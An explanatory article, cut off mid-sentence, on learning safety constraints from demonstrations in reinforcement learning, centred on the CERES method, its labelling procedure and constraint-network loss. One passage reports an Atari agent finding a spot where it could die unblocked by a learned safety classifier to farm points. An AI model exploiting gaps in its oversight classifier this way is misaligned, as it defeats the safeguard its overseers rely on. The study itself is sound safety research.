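# Learning safety constraints from demonstrations to limit exploration in reinforcement learning

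## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to judge than to write down, as in board games or robot control. Some of the actions an agent tries will do damage, which only wastes time in a simulator but breaks equipment on a real robot arm or power grid. Researchers call the problem of avoiding such damage safe exploration. One approach is to learn a model of what is unsafe from labelled examples of behaviour, and use it to restrict what the agent may try during training.

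### States, actions and rewards

*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research in Tokyo, uses a small maze that illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. An agent moves in a square world two units wide, with a hole in the middle and a target somewhere on the floor. The state is what the agent observes at a given moment, here its own position and the target's. The action is a step of at most 0.1 units in any direction. After each step the agent receives a reward: +10 for reaching the target, −10 for falling into the hole or hitting the outer border, −0.01 for every step, and a further small penalty that shrinks as the agent gets closer to the target. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and in this maze it ends when the agent reaches the target, fails, or has taken 100 steps.

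A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually random to some degree: Pham and colleagues use a neural network that outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the agent draws its next step from that curve. The spread produces exploration, meaning that the agent sometimes takes steps other than the one it currently rates best, and so finds out what they lead to. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected discounted return,

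$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward for moving from state $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ by action $a_i$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The whole arrangement is a Markov decision process, so called because the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on the history before them.

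*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) defines an on-policy algorithm as one that can train only on experience generated by the current policy. Such an algorithm therefore discards its stored experience after every update, whereas an off-policy algorithm can keep training on everything the agent has collected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents PPO, an on-policy algorithm that alternates between running the current policy, often in several parallel copies, and making several passes of updates over the resulting batch. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in one round.

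Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms with no memory of past experience or model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Pham and colleagues build on PPO, which is one such algorithm, but they partly get around this problem by training their constraint on stored examples.

### Limits on cost

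Researchers usually specify safety separately from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each with a threshold $d_i$, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose costs stay within their thresholds. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature. A step that ends above the maximum incurs a high cost, any other step incurs little or none, and the reward depends only on how well the process runs.

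"Within the threshold" can mean quite different things. A cumulative constraint limits the expected total over an episode,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d,$$

while a hard constraint requires $c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi$ at every single step, with probability 1, for some fixed limit $\xi$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations, and most of the variety comes from whether the limit applies to a sum or to each step, and to an average or to every possible run. There is middle ground. A chance constraint, for instance, caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

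The cumulative and hard constraints differ widely in practice. Ray and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move among hazards. In their experiments, a robot may take an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. It can meet this limit by touching hazards for 25 steps in every episode, or by avoiding them for 39 episodes and spending the whole of the fortieth inside one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) ranks the cumulative constraint as weaker than a limit at each step. Most methods that learn by interacting with the environment still use the cumulative constraint, according to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which replaces it with a hard one.

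*Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a hard constraint, one that holds at every step, amounts to an ordinary Markov decision process in which the available actions depend on the state. If a learned constraint can identify those actions, the agent can maximize reward as before, choosing only among them.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

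Any of these limits can apply to the finished policy or to the whole of training, and a method may meet them only for the finished policy. An agent that crashes ten thousand times during training and then never again has a safe final policy, but its training was unsafe. Ray and colleagues therefore measure both the policy's cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost since training began divided by the total number of steps taken. Their limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Even this is generous, since a run that exactly met it over the 10 million steps for which they train their simpler robots would contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

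Mistakes during learning hardly matter in simulation, but in applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, a single serious mistake may be irreversible. Wachi and colleagues associate these applications with hard constraints during learning.

### Why a penalty is a poor substitute

The maze already has a penalty of −10 for failure, but even a large penalty is a poor substitute for a separate constraint. Pham and colleagues describe how an agent moves recklessly when the collision penalty is low and is discouraged from exploring when it is high.

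A calculation shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the failure penalty is $p$, the maze's other rewards are unchanged, and there is no discounting or distance term. A skilled agent can reach the target by a 10-step route along the edge of the hole or a 40-step route well clear of it. On the short route, randomness in its steps makes it fall into the hole once in 100 runs. The short route is worth $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01p - 0.1$, or $9.8 - 0.01p$ (counting the penalty for all ten steps even when it falls), and the long one is worth $10 - 0.4 = 9.6$. A beginner falls half the time on the long route, so for it that route is worth $4.6 - 0.5p$. Standing still until the episode runs out is worth $-1$.

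| Failure penalty $p$ | Skilled, short route | Skilled, long route | Beginner, long route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.75 | 9.60 | 2.1 | −1 |
| 10 | 9.70 | 9.60 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 15 | 9.65 | 9.60 | −2.9 | −1 |
| 50 | 9.30 | 9.60 | −20.4 | −1 |

The skilled agent prefers the safe route only when $p$ exceeds 20. The beginner does better standing still once $p$ exceeds 11.2, and a beginner that stands still never becomes skilled. So no penalty works for both agents, and at 15 the beginner stands still while the skilled agent still doesn't prefer the safe route. These crash rates are illustrative. If the beginner fell only one time in ten, it would keep trying at any penalty below 96, so penalties between 20 and 96 would work. But nobody knows the crash rates before training, so finding the workable range means training the agent repeatedly.

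Now suppose a mechanism blocks every step that would end in the hole, so the size of $p$ no longer matters. The skilled agent takes the short route, scores 9.9 and never falls. The beginner's failed attempts end in a timeout instead of a fall, so an attempt is worth $0.5 \times 9.6 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4.3$, and trying is better than standing still.

Ray and colleagues argue more generally that a designer cannot calculate, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. They add that even a penalty that would make the ideal final policy safe does not require safe behavior during training.

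Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints over penalties throughout deep learning, and add a mathematical reason. Their example is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. If a penalty $c \sin x$ replaces the limit, no value of $c$ gives this answer. For any $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and for any $c$ above 1 it is at 0, where $\sin x$ is far below the limit. A suitable coefficient may exist for better-behaved problems, but finding it takes a lot of computation. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, reaching a target of 50% sparsity in a neural network by adjusting the penalty took seven full training runs.

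They do not claim that constraints are always the right choice. If safety is one preference to be traded against others, such as speed or cost, a penalty may express exactly what the designer wants. They also grant that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn the constraint itself.

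A common compromise is the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty coefficient while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. In tests by Ray and colleagues across 18 Safety Gym environments, PPO with this method ended training with about 3% of plain PPO's excess cost and 24% of its return. The method improves safety much less during training, because the coefficient typically starts at zero and rises only after the agent has broken the limit.

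### What demonstrations can supply

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the cost function. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that this only moves the difficulty from the reward to the cost function, since a mistake in either can produce an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues agree that the cost function has to be specified somehow, but reply that an algorithm can learn it from human data. They also conjecture, without testing it, that a learned constraint will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, as a rule against striking people would apply whatever the robot is building.

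The data are often demonstrations, which record states and the actions that a person or another agent took in them. A demonstration can supply a policy to copy, a reward to infer, or a limit to respect. Copying the policy is called behaviour cloning, and inferring the reward is called inverse reinforcement learning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) divide the imitation learning chapter of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* into these two branches. Pham and colleagues note that cloning often needs enormous amounts of data, that reward inference can do badly when the demonstrations are imperfect, and that even a correctly inferred reward may not be enough to train a policy.

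A demonstrator needs less skill to teach a safety constraint than to teach the task itself. Someone who wanders around the maze for 80 steps before reaching the target is a poor model to copy, but each step is still evidence that a particular place was safe. CERES, the algorithm by Pham and colleagues that is the main example below, learns constraints from examples of both safe and unsafe actions. Inverse constraint learning, a later family of methods, usually starts from safe demonstrations and a known reward, and infers what the demonstrator must have been avoiding.

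### What the model classifies, and how it errs

Either way, the result is a constraint model, a learned function that classifies a state, or an action in a state, as allowed or not. A classifier of states identifies which states to avoid, so to use it before acting, the agent must also predict where an action will lead. A classifier of state-action pairs evaluates the proposed action directly, so it can forbid accelerating and allow braking in the same state. Pham and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose permitted acceleration depends on the distance to the car ahead. Either kind of classifier needs a state that includes the relevant information. For example, being ten metres from a wall is safe at walking pace but not at motorway speed, and no model can distinguish the two cases from position alone.

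A constraint model can err by allowing an unsafe action or state, called a missed hazard, or by forbidding a safe one, called a false alarm. A violation is a step at which the agent breaks the true constraint, whether or not the model allowed it. A missed hazard leads to a violation only if the agent takes that action or enters that state.

Overall accuracy does not distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. If 950 of 1,000 labelled actions are safe, a model that allows every action is 95% accurate and misses every hazard. During exploration, the agent can correct a missed hazard after an accident, because trying the action and failing produces a new unsafe example. A false alarm can persist because the agent never takes the forbidden action and so never collects evidence that it was harmless. If that action lies on the only path to the target, the agent stays safe but cannot complete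 its task.

To build such a model, a person or procedure first labels actions as safe or unsafe, and a network trains on the labels. During exploration, the trained model blocks or corrects the actions the agent proposes. The new experience is stored, and the model keeps learning from it. If several copies of the agent run in parallel, they have to share what they find. The remaining questions are what safety anyone can guarantee with a model that may be wrong, and how to test it.

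## Labelling actions as safe or unsafe

A constraint model trains on labelled pairs of a state and the action an agent took in it. Pham and colleagues call every such pair a demonstration, whether a person or a program produced it. A positive demonstration leaves the agent able to avoid failure, while a negative one causes failure immediately or makes it inevitable. An uncertain demonstration is one that nobody has yet been able to classify as positive or negative. The labels concern only safety, so a clumsy step away from the target is still positive if the agent can still avoid failure afterwards.

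CERES needs both positive and negative examples. Any competent person can supply positive examples by doing the task, but negative examples are harder to collect because such a person seldom crashes.

### Human trajectories in a fixed maze

Pham and colleagues began with the small maze described earlier, in which the hole never moves. The agent and the target are circles 0.05 units across, and each episode starts with both at random positions on the floor. The agent proposes a horizontal and a vertical displacement, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and the environment shortens any step longer than 0.1 to that length. The agent has no momentum, so it stops after each step.

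A person steered the agent with a mouse through 500 trajectories, without instructions on how to reach the target. These produced 7,228 pairs, or about 14 per trajectory, and Pham and colleagues labelled all of them positive. This labelling is sound in this maze because an agent that survives a step can always stand still afterwards, so surviving one step shows that failure is avoidable.

They then generated 15,994 negative pairs with two shortcuts. In one, they tried full-length steps in directions all around the agent from each state the person had visited, and kept those that ended in the hole or at the outer border. If the agent is 0.06 from a straight wall (ignoring the agent's width), about 30% of directions fail. If it is more than 0.1 from any obstacle, none do, so this method yields no negatives on open floor.

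Pham and colleagues' other shortcut was to reverse the person's path. If action $x_i$ took the agent from state $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$, they labelled the opposite action, $-x_i$, as negative in $s_{i+1}$. But the target in this maze does not move and the agent carries no speed from one step to the next, so the opposite action returns the agent to exactly the earlier state, where it was safe. Every reversed step is therefore mislabelled by the definition above. For example, if the person steers to within 0.02 of the hole, stepping back the same way is one of the safest moves available, yet it is labelled unsafe. If Pham and colleagues reversed every recorded step, as many as 7,228 of their negatives, or 45%, are safe actions.

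A demonstrator who wanders also creates contradictory labels. If they step right and then left, the left step is labelled positive because they took it and negative because it reverses the step right.

The reversed labels do carry information about progress. The state includes the target's position, and the person was usually approaching the target, so a network trained on these labels will tend to forbid moving away from it. That probably helps the agent finish sooner, but it is guidance about the task, so some of the improvement in this maze may come from that guidance rather than from safety. Pham and colleagues also describe positive and negative demonstrations more loosely, as aiming to complete the task and aiming to fail it, and reversal fits that description better.

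Neither shortcut uses the maze's rewards of +10 for the target and −10 for failure. *Action Shaping from Demonstration for Fast Reinforcement Learning* (Pham, Agravante and colleagues, 2022) is an IBM patent that describes the same two shortcuts in the same kind of maze, with rewards of +100 and −200. The paper's example data are in a public code repository, which IBM archived in July 2024.

Pham and colleagues state that these shortcuts work only because the maze and its dynamics are simple. Trying out actions becomes impractical as the number of action dimensions grows. With ten values per dimension, a two-dimensional step requires 100 trials per state, while a robot arm with seven joints requires ten million. There may also be no suitable demonstrator, for instance if a robot has to carry heavy loads or work to sub-millimetre accuracy. And in many tasks, an action's consequences appear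 only several steps later.

### Why one step is not enough

Their second environment has this last problem. The holes change position in every episode, and in some versions the agent controls a force that changes its velocity, rather than choosing its next position. The state then also includes the velocity and the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. An agent at full speed cannot stop within one step, so surviving a step no longer shows that the action was safe.

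Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, illustrate this with a car approaching a pedestrian. The car has not hit anyone, but it is too close and moving too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one.

Suppose an action leaves the agent moving at 0.3 units per second towards a wall 0.08 units away, too wide to steer around. Its maximum deceleration is 0.5 units per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

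$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.3^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 0.09,$$

so it will hit the wall whatever it does. With full braking and steps of 0.1 seconds, it moves as follows.

| Steps taken | Speed | Distance to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.0800 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0300 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 |

A test that looks one step ahead detects no danger here, because the agent would still be 0.0475 from the wall after one step even if it accelerated as hard as it brakes. A three-step test also labels the action that led here positive, because a braking agent is still moving freely after three steps. Only a test that looks four or more steps ahead labels the action negative.

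Errors of this kind produce missed hazards, because the constraint model learns to allow actions that make failure unavoidable. Looking further ahead fixes this. In this example, stopping from a speed of 0.3 takes 0.6 seconds, so six steps are enough to detect every irrecoverable approach at that speed or below. Thomas and colleagues assume more generally that failure must follow from any irrecoverable state within some number of steps, $H^*$. This assumption is reasonable for braking, but it does not hold for a vehicle that has gone too far to return and refuel, if its tank may last for an unpredictable number of hours.

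### Labelling by attempted recovery

CERES produces its own labels while the agent trains, using a look-ahead of $n_s$ steps that the designer chooses to suit the dynamics. A state-action pair is positive if some continuation from the resulting state avoids failure for $n_s$ steps, and negative otherwise.

Some labels follow directly from a trajectory of the task policy. For example, if a run of 40 steps ends in a crash and $n_s = 6$, the 40th pair is negative. The first 33 are positive because the agent continued for more than six steps after each of them. The six pairs in between are uncertain, since the agent crashed soon afterwards, but perhaps only because it failed to brake.

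To find out, CERES trains a recovery policy only to avoid failure. Its episodes start from the uncertain states that the task policy visited. It earns +1 for each step it survives and $-n_s$ if it fails, and reaching the target earns nothing. With $n_s = 6$ and no discounting, surviving all six steps scores 6, crashing on the fourth scores $3 - 6 = -3$, and crashing on the first scores −6. Every failed attempt scores below zero, but later crashes score higher than earlier ones, so the policy is rewarded for delaying a crash even before it can avoid one.

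If the recovery policy survives for $n_s$ steps, CERES labels as positive the pair that led to the policy's starting state and all earlier pairs in the trajectory, because an agent that can escape after step 36 could also have escaped after step 34 by taking the same two steps and then the same escape. If the policy fails in all $n_a$ attempts, CERES labels that pair and all later ones negative, since an agent that cannot escape after step 36 still cannot escape after step 38. Both arguments are clearest when the same action in the same state always has the same result.

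Each trajectory that ends in a crash therefore has at most one point where the labels change from positive to negative, and CERES can find it by testing the middle uncertain pair first. Either result determines the labels of half of the remaining pairs. With 64 uncertain steps, this takes about six tests instead of as many as 64. Each test can require several recovery episodes, so with $n_a = 5$ the maximum falls from 320 episodes to about 30.

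### What the procedure needs

The environment has to report why each episode ended, so that timeouts aren't mistaken for failures. The last pair is labelled negative if the episode ended in failure, positive if the agent reached the target, and uncertain if the agent ran out of time.

CERES also needs a way to return the environment to a chosen state, including the agent's velocity. This is easy in most simulators. Where no such function exists, Pham and colleagues suggest replaying the recorded actions from the start of the trajectory, provided the environment can be controlled finely enough. On a physical robot, either method would mean deliberately recreating a dangerous situation, and the robot would crash $n_a$ times for every test that ends in a negative label. Because the procedure reduces the task policy's accidents by causing accidents for the recovery policy, it is worthwhile only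 where crashes do little damage.

### How recovery labels go wrong

A successful recovery is strong evidence that an action is safe, because the agent actually survived. The positive label can still be wrong if $n_s$ is too small, as in the braking example. A failed recovery is much weaker evidence that an action is unsafe, because a negative label means that no policy could escape, and the failure shows only that this policy did not escape in $n_a$ attempts.

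So a weak recovery policy causes recoverable states to be labelled negative. If the policy would escape from a particular state 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is about 17% with five attempts and about 3% with ten. More attempts help if the policy occasionally succeeds, but not if it has never learned to brake, which is likely early in training. A constraint model trained on these wrong labels raises false alarms, and the labels can remain among the stored examples after the recovery policy has improved.

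Testing from the middle makes each mistake affect more labels. Suppose the agent could recover after any of the first 50 steps in a stretch of 64, but the recovery policy fails every attempt at step 32. CERES then labels everything from step 32 onwards negative, including 19 recoverable pairs, and keeps searching the first 31. A lucky survival does less harm in a deterministic environment, because even one escape proves that escape was possible.

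The constraint model can also interfere with the recovery policy, since it may wrongly classify an action as unsafe and block it, which prevents the agent from learning that the action is safe. Pham and colleagues report good results from applying the constraint only to the task policy, which lets the recovery policy try a wider range of actions. They also label the action the agent carried out rather than the one its policy proposed, because the constraint may have changed the proposed action.

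### People as the source of labels

Before CERES, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) obtained labels from a person who prevented accidents. The person watched an agent play Atari games at reduced speed for about four and a half hours, blocking each catastrophic action it proposed and substituting a safe one. Every decision to block or allow an action became a label, and a classifier trained on these labels then took over from the person.

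This has a clear advantage over CERES because the agent does not have to crash to produce a negative example. The disadvantage is that nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done, so nothing later corrects an overcautious overseer's false alarms.

Saunders and colleagues also avoided most of the look-ahead problem by choosing catastrophes that the agent could still avert just before they happened. In *Pong*, for example, they counted the paddle coming too close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, which the agent could avert by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point would have been much harder to label, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. With these choices, the agents had no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, where deaths were more varied, the catastrophe rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to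 0.0001.

The *Road Runner* result depended on careful labels. With an early version of the classifier, the agent eventually found a place at the top of the screen where it could die without being blocked, which let it repeat the first level for extra points. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the classifier. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001.

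Human labelling becomes very expensive when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In *Pong* the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. The ratio was so low only because an untrained agent constantly tried the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. A more competent agent is therefore more expensive to learn safety labels from.

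*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the number of questions by using the same ordering as CERES. A person is asked whether a state is reversible, meaning that the agent could still get back from it unaided. Within a stretch of steps, all the reversible states come before the irreversible ones, so labelling 10,000 steps takes only about 14 answers. On robot manipulation tasks, the method needed around 100 human interventions in 3 million steps. But the person answers after the event, so the method saves labour without preventing the agent from getting stuck in the first place.

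### Learned resets

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), which Pham and colleagues describe as related to CERES, had already used a second policy, called the reset policy, to judge whether an action was safe. The reset policy learns to return the agent to its starting conditions. It also learns a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward the reset policy will earn if the agent takes a given action now. If the Q-value for the task policy's proposed action is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the agent carries out the action. When the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is the estimated probability of a successful return.

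Being able to return is a stricter standard than being able to survive. If the designer had defined failure as a collision, CERES would label a robot's pushing a puck off its table as positive, because the robot has not crashed. Eysenbach and colleagues treat the push as irreversible because the robot cannot retrieve the puck. Their method also does not need to restore chosen states, because the reset policy starts wherever the task policy stopped.

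It has the same difficulty proving that escape is impossible. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible after the reset policy has failed $N$ times, and then ask for a hard reset, in which a person would reset the environment by hand. They acknowledge that repeated failure is necessary for irreversibility but not sufficient. In a simulated pushing task, allowing one attempt led to 64% fewer hard resets than standard training would have used. Allowing four attempts cut the number by a further factor of 2.5 but reduced the reward by less than 25%, because the agent learns nothing while it tries to leave a state it cannot leave.

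They also show that too much caution can keep an agent from solving its task. They trained several Q-value estimates at once and, in a small grid world, compared rules for combining them. With a high threshold, the agent failed to solve the task if it stopped whenever any one estimate, or the average, was too low. It explored efficiently only if it stopped when all the estimates were too low. In their continuous control tasks, however, the choice of rule made little difference.

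Eysenbach and colleagues note that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. CERES has the same limitation when it starts without demonstrations. Work on physical robots still usually relies on human intervention to avoid this. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most such systems require the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. One of them, RLIF, gives the agent a negative reward when a person steps in, so the correction need not be good. *UniIntervene++* instead trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and keeps the person as a backup.

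## Training a network to predict which actions are allowed

The constraint model in CERES is a neural network, called the constraint network, trained on the labelled pairs described above. It takes a state and outputs limits on the action, so one query per step gives the full range of actions the agent may take.

### Linear limits on the action

An action is a vector $x$, which in the maze has a horizontal component $x_1$ and a vertical component $x_2$. Each limit is a linear inequality, such as $2x_1 - x_2 \le 3$. Its general form is $g_i \cdot x \le h_i$, where the vector $g_i$ sets the direction of the boundary and the number $h_i$ sets its position. With two action components the boundary is a straight line, and the limit allows everything on one side of it. Stacking the limits gives

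$$G(s)\,x \le h(s),$$

where $G$ has one row for each limit. Both $G$ and $h$ depend on the state $s$, so the network can allow a long step to the right on open floor and forbid the same step beside a wall.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers required the user to supply $G$ and $h$, whereas CERES needs only labelled examples. An engineer can sometimes derive $G$ and $h$ from the equations of physics, but Pham and colleagues call this cumbersome and possibly imprecise, since it depends on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings.

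### The training loss

For each limit, let $c_i(x) = g_i \cdot x - h_i$. This is positive when the action breaks the limit, and zero or negative when the action meets it. Pham and colleagues define two margins from it:

$$M^S_i = \max(0, -c_i(x)), \qquad M^V_i = \max(0, c_i(x)).$$

The satisfaction margin $M^S_i$ measures how much room the action has left before it breaks the limit, and the violation margin $M^V_i$ measures how far past the limit it goes. (Here "violation" refers to the learned limit, which may differ from the true constraint.)

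An action is forbidden if it breaks even one limit, so a positive example must meet every limit, while a negative example needs to break only one. Suppose the agent is in a corner, with one wall to its right and another above it. A step to the right is unsafe only because of the right-hand wall. If training required this step to break the limit for the upper wall too, that limit would have to forbid the agent from staying at the same height, even though doing so is harmless.

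The loss, which training tries to reduce, is therefore the largest violation margin for a positive example and the smallest satisfaction margin for a negative one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \delta \max_i M^V_i + (1-\delta) \min_i M^S_i,$$

with $\delta = 1$ for a positive example and $\delta = 0$ for a negative one. For example, suppose the network predicts the limits $x_1 \le 0.03$ and $x_2 \le 0.05$ in three different states, and there is one labelled action from each.

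| Action | Label | Limit $x_1 \le 0.03$ | Limit $x_2 \le 0.05$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.02) | positive | broken by 0.02 | met with 0.03 to spare | 0.02 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | negative | met with 0.01 to spare | met with 0.04 to spare | 0.01 |
| (0.08, 0) | negative | broken by 0.05 | met with 0.05 to spare | 0 |

Each example affects at most one limit at a time. The positive example pushes the horizontal limit outwards, from 0.03 towards 0.05. The negative example at (0.02, 0.01) pulls the same limit inwards, towards 0.02, because that is the smallest change that would exclude the example. The negative example at (0.08, 0) changes nothing, since the network already forbids it.

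### Which limit should a negative example break?

A negative label does not identify which limit the action should violate, so training tightens the nearest one, even if a different limit should change. Suppose the limits are $x_1 \le 0.08$ and $x_2 \le 0.06$, and a step of (0.06, 0.05) hits a wall on the right. The step is 0.02 below the horizontal limit but only 0.01 below the vertical one, so training tightens the vertical limit. The network then misclassifies safe upward steps as unsafe until enough positive examples loosen that limit.

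*Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026), a theoretical paper on a similar problem, shows why finding the right limit can take a lot of computation. It studies how to learn a region bounded by $k$ flat surfaces from labelled points. One step in its argument succeeds only if every negative point in a sample lies beyond the same surface. For $M$ points this happens with probability $k^{-M}$, so the procedure needs roughly $k^M$ repetitions, or 1,024 for two surfaces and ten points. CERES avoids this search by always choosing the nearest limit, but it is not guaranteed to find the best arrangement.

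### No safety margin

The loss for a negative example reaches zero when the action lies on the boundary. In the table, the example at (0.02, 0.01) has zero loss once the horizontal limit has moved to $x_1 \le 0.02$. But the example still meets that limit, so the network allows an action labelled unsafe. Pham and colleagues require a negative example to have $c_i(x) > 0$ for at least one limit, but their loss is already zero at $c_i(x) = 0$.

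Even a gap this small matters because action projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, which is always on the boundary. An agent that keeps trying to walk into a wall will therefore keep taking the most extreme step the network allows.

A common remedy in machine learning is to require a gap between negative examples and the limits that exclude them. Replacing the negative term with $\min_i \max(0, m - c_i(x))$ keeps the loss above zero until the action is at least $m$ beyond some limit. With $m = 0.005$, the negative example at (0.02, 0.01) would push the horizontal limit to 0.015, which would wrongly reject safe actions between 0.015 and 0.02. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* assumes a gap on the allowed side, with every positive point at least a fixed distance inside every surface. CERES requires no gap on either side.

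### Preventing meaningless limits

As it stands, the loss has a useless solution. If every entry of $G$ and $h$ is zero, each limit becomes $0 \le 0$, so the network allows every action. All the margins are also zero, so the loss is zero for every example.

The underlying problem is that the loss depends on the scale of the numbers, while the allowed set does not. The limits $x_1 \le 0.03$ and $0.1x_1 \le 0.003$ allow exactly the same actions, but the margins are ten times smaller with the second version. Training can therefore reduce the loss just by shrinking its outputs. Dividing by the length of $g_i$ removes this dependence, because

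$$\frac{g_i \cdot x - h_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}$$

is the signed distance from the action to the boundary, whatever the scale.

Pham and colleagues found that doing this division inside the loss caused new problems. The loss no longer depended on the length of $g_i$, so the network's outputs could grow indefinitely, or shrink until the division caused numerical errors.

The network outputs the direction of each limit as angles instead of outputting the vector $g_i$ itself. In two dimensions it outputs one angle $\phi$, and $g_i = (\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$ always has length 1. An angle of 0° gives a limit on steps to the right, and 90° gives a limit on upward steps. For an action with $n$ components, the network outputs $n-1$ angles and one offset for each limit, so a robot arm with seven joints needs six angles per limit. Sines and cosines are differentiable, so the usual training methods still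 work.

### Keeping at least one action available

Two limits can each be reasonable but contradict each other. For example, no action satisfies both $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_1 \ge 2$, so a projection onto them has no solution. This can happen in states for which the training data do not include both a positive and a negative example. If the data near a state contain only negative examples, training can tighten the limits until they exclude every action, because there are no positive examples to counteract it.

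Requiring every $h_i$ to be at least zero would prevent this, because the action $x = 0$ would then always meet every limit. In the fixed maze, that action means standing still, which is safe. But when the agent controls a force, a zero action means coasting, possibly towards a wall. Pham and colleagues therefore let the guaranteed action be any chosen point $\hat{x}$, called the interior point, and write

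$$h = G\hat{x} + h_+, \qquad h_+ \ge 0.$$

Substituting the interior point $\hat{x}$ into $Gx \le h$ gives $0 \le h_+$, which is always true. The designer can fix $\hat{x}$ by hand, or the network can learn one that all the limits share.

They also restrict each entry of $h_+$ to between 10% and 100% of half the action range. In the maze, each action component runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so every boundary lies 0.01 to 0.1 from the interior point. The lower bound preserves some room to explore, since two opposing limits at their tightest still leave a strip 0.02 wide. The upper bound keeps the limits from being too far away to have any effect. If the interior point is zero, a limit at its loosest just touches the circle of steps the agent can take, which suits open floor.

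The interior point is always allowed, even when no action is safe. In the earlier braking example, the agent was moving too fast to stop before the wall, so every possible force is a negative example and a correct constraint would allow none of them. The network must still allow the interior point and everything within 10% of half the action range around it, so some missed hazards are inevitable. The labels also don't identify the least harmful action, since braking hard and accelerating are both negative. An empty allowed set would have shown that no action was safe, but with an interior point the projection always returns an action, and the agent carries it out as usual.

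### The patent

IBM applied for a patent on the method in July 2018, two months before the CERES paper appeared, and received it in November 2022. The patent, by Pham and colleagues, describes the two margins, the loss and the use of angles to avoid the all-zero solution, but not the interior point. Its main claim covers training a network so that good demonstrations satisfy all constraints and bad ones break at least one, then using those constraints to restrict exploration. The claim is not limited to linear constraints, which the patent gives only as an example.

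The patent presents the method mainly as a way to learn faster. It defines a constraint as a condition an action must satisfy to be valid for a given task, which could include following a route or saving power as well as avoiding collisions. The main claim specifies that restricted actions reach the goal faster than unrestricted ones. This fits the reversed-step labels, which mostly give guidance about the task. Depending on the labels, the same loss can train the network on a task preference as easily as on a safety rule.

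### Fitting limits to a measurement

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, also learned linear limits, but from measurements. Their method needs a safety signal, which is a measurable quantity such as a temperature or a distance, with a known limit $C$. A network $g(s)$ predicts how the action will change the signal over one step:

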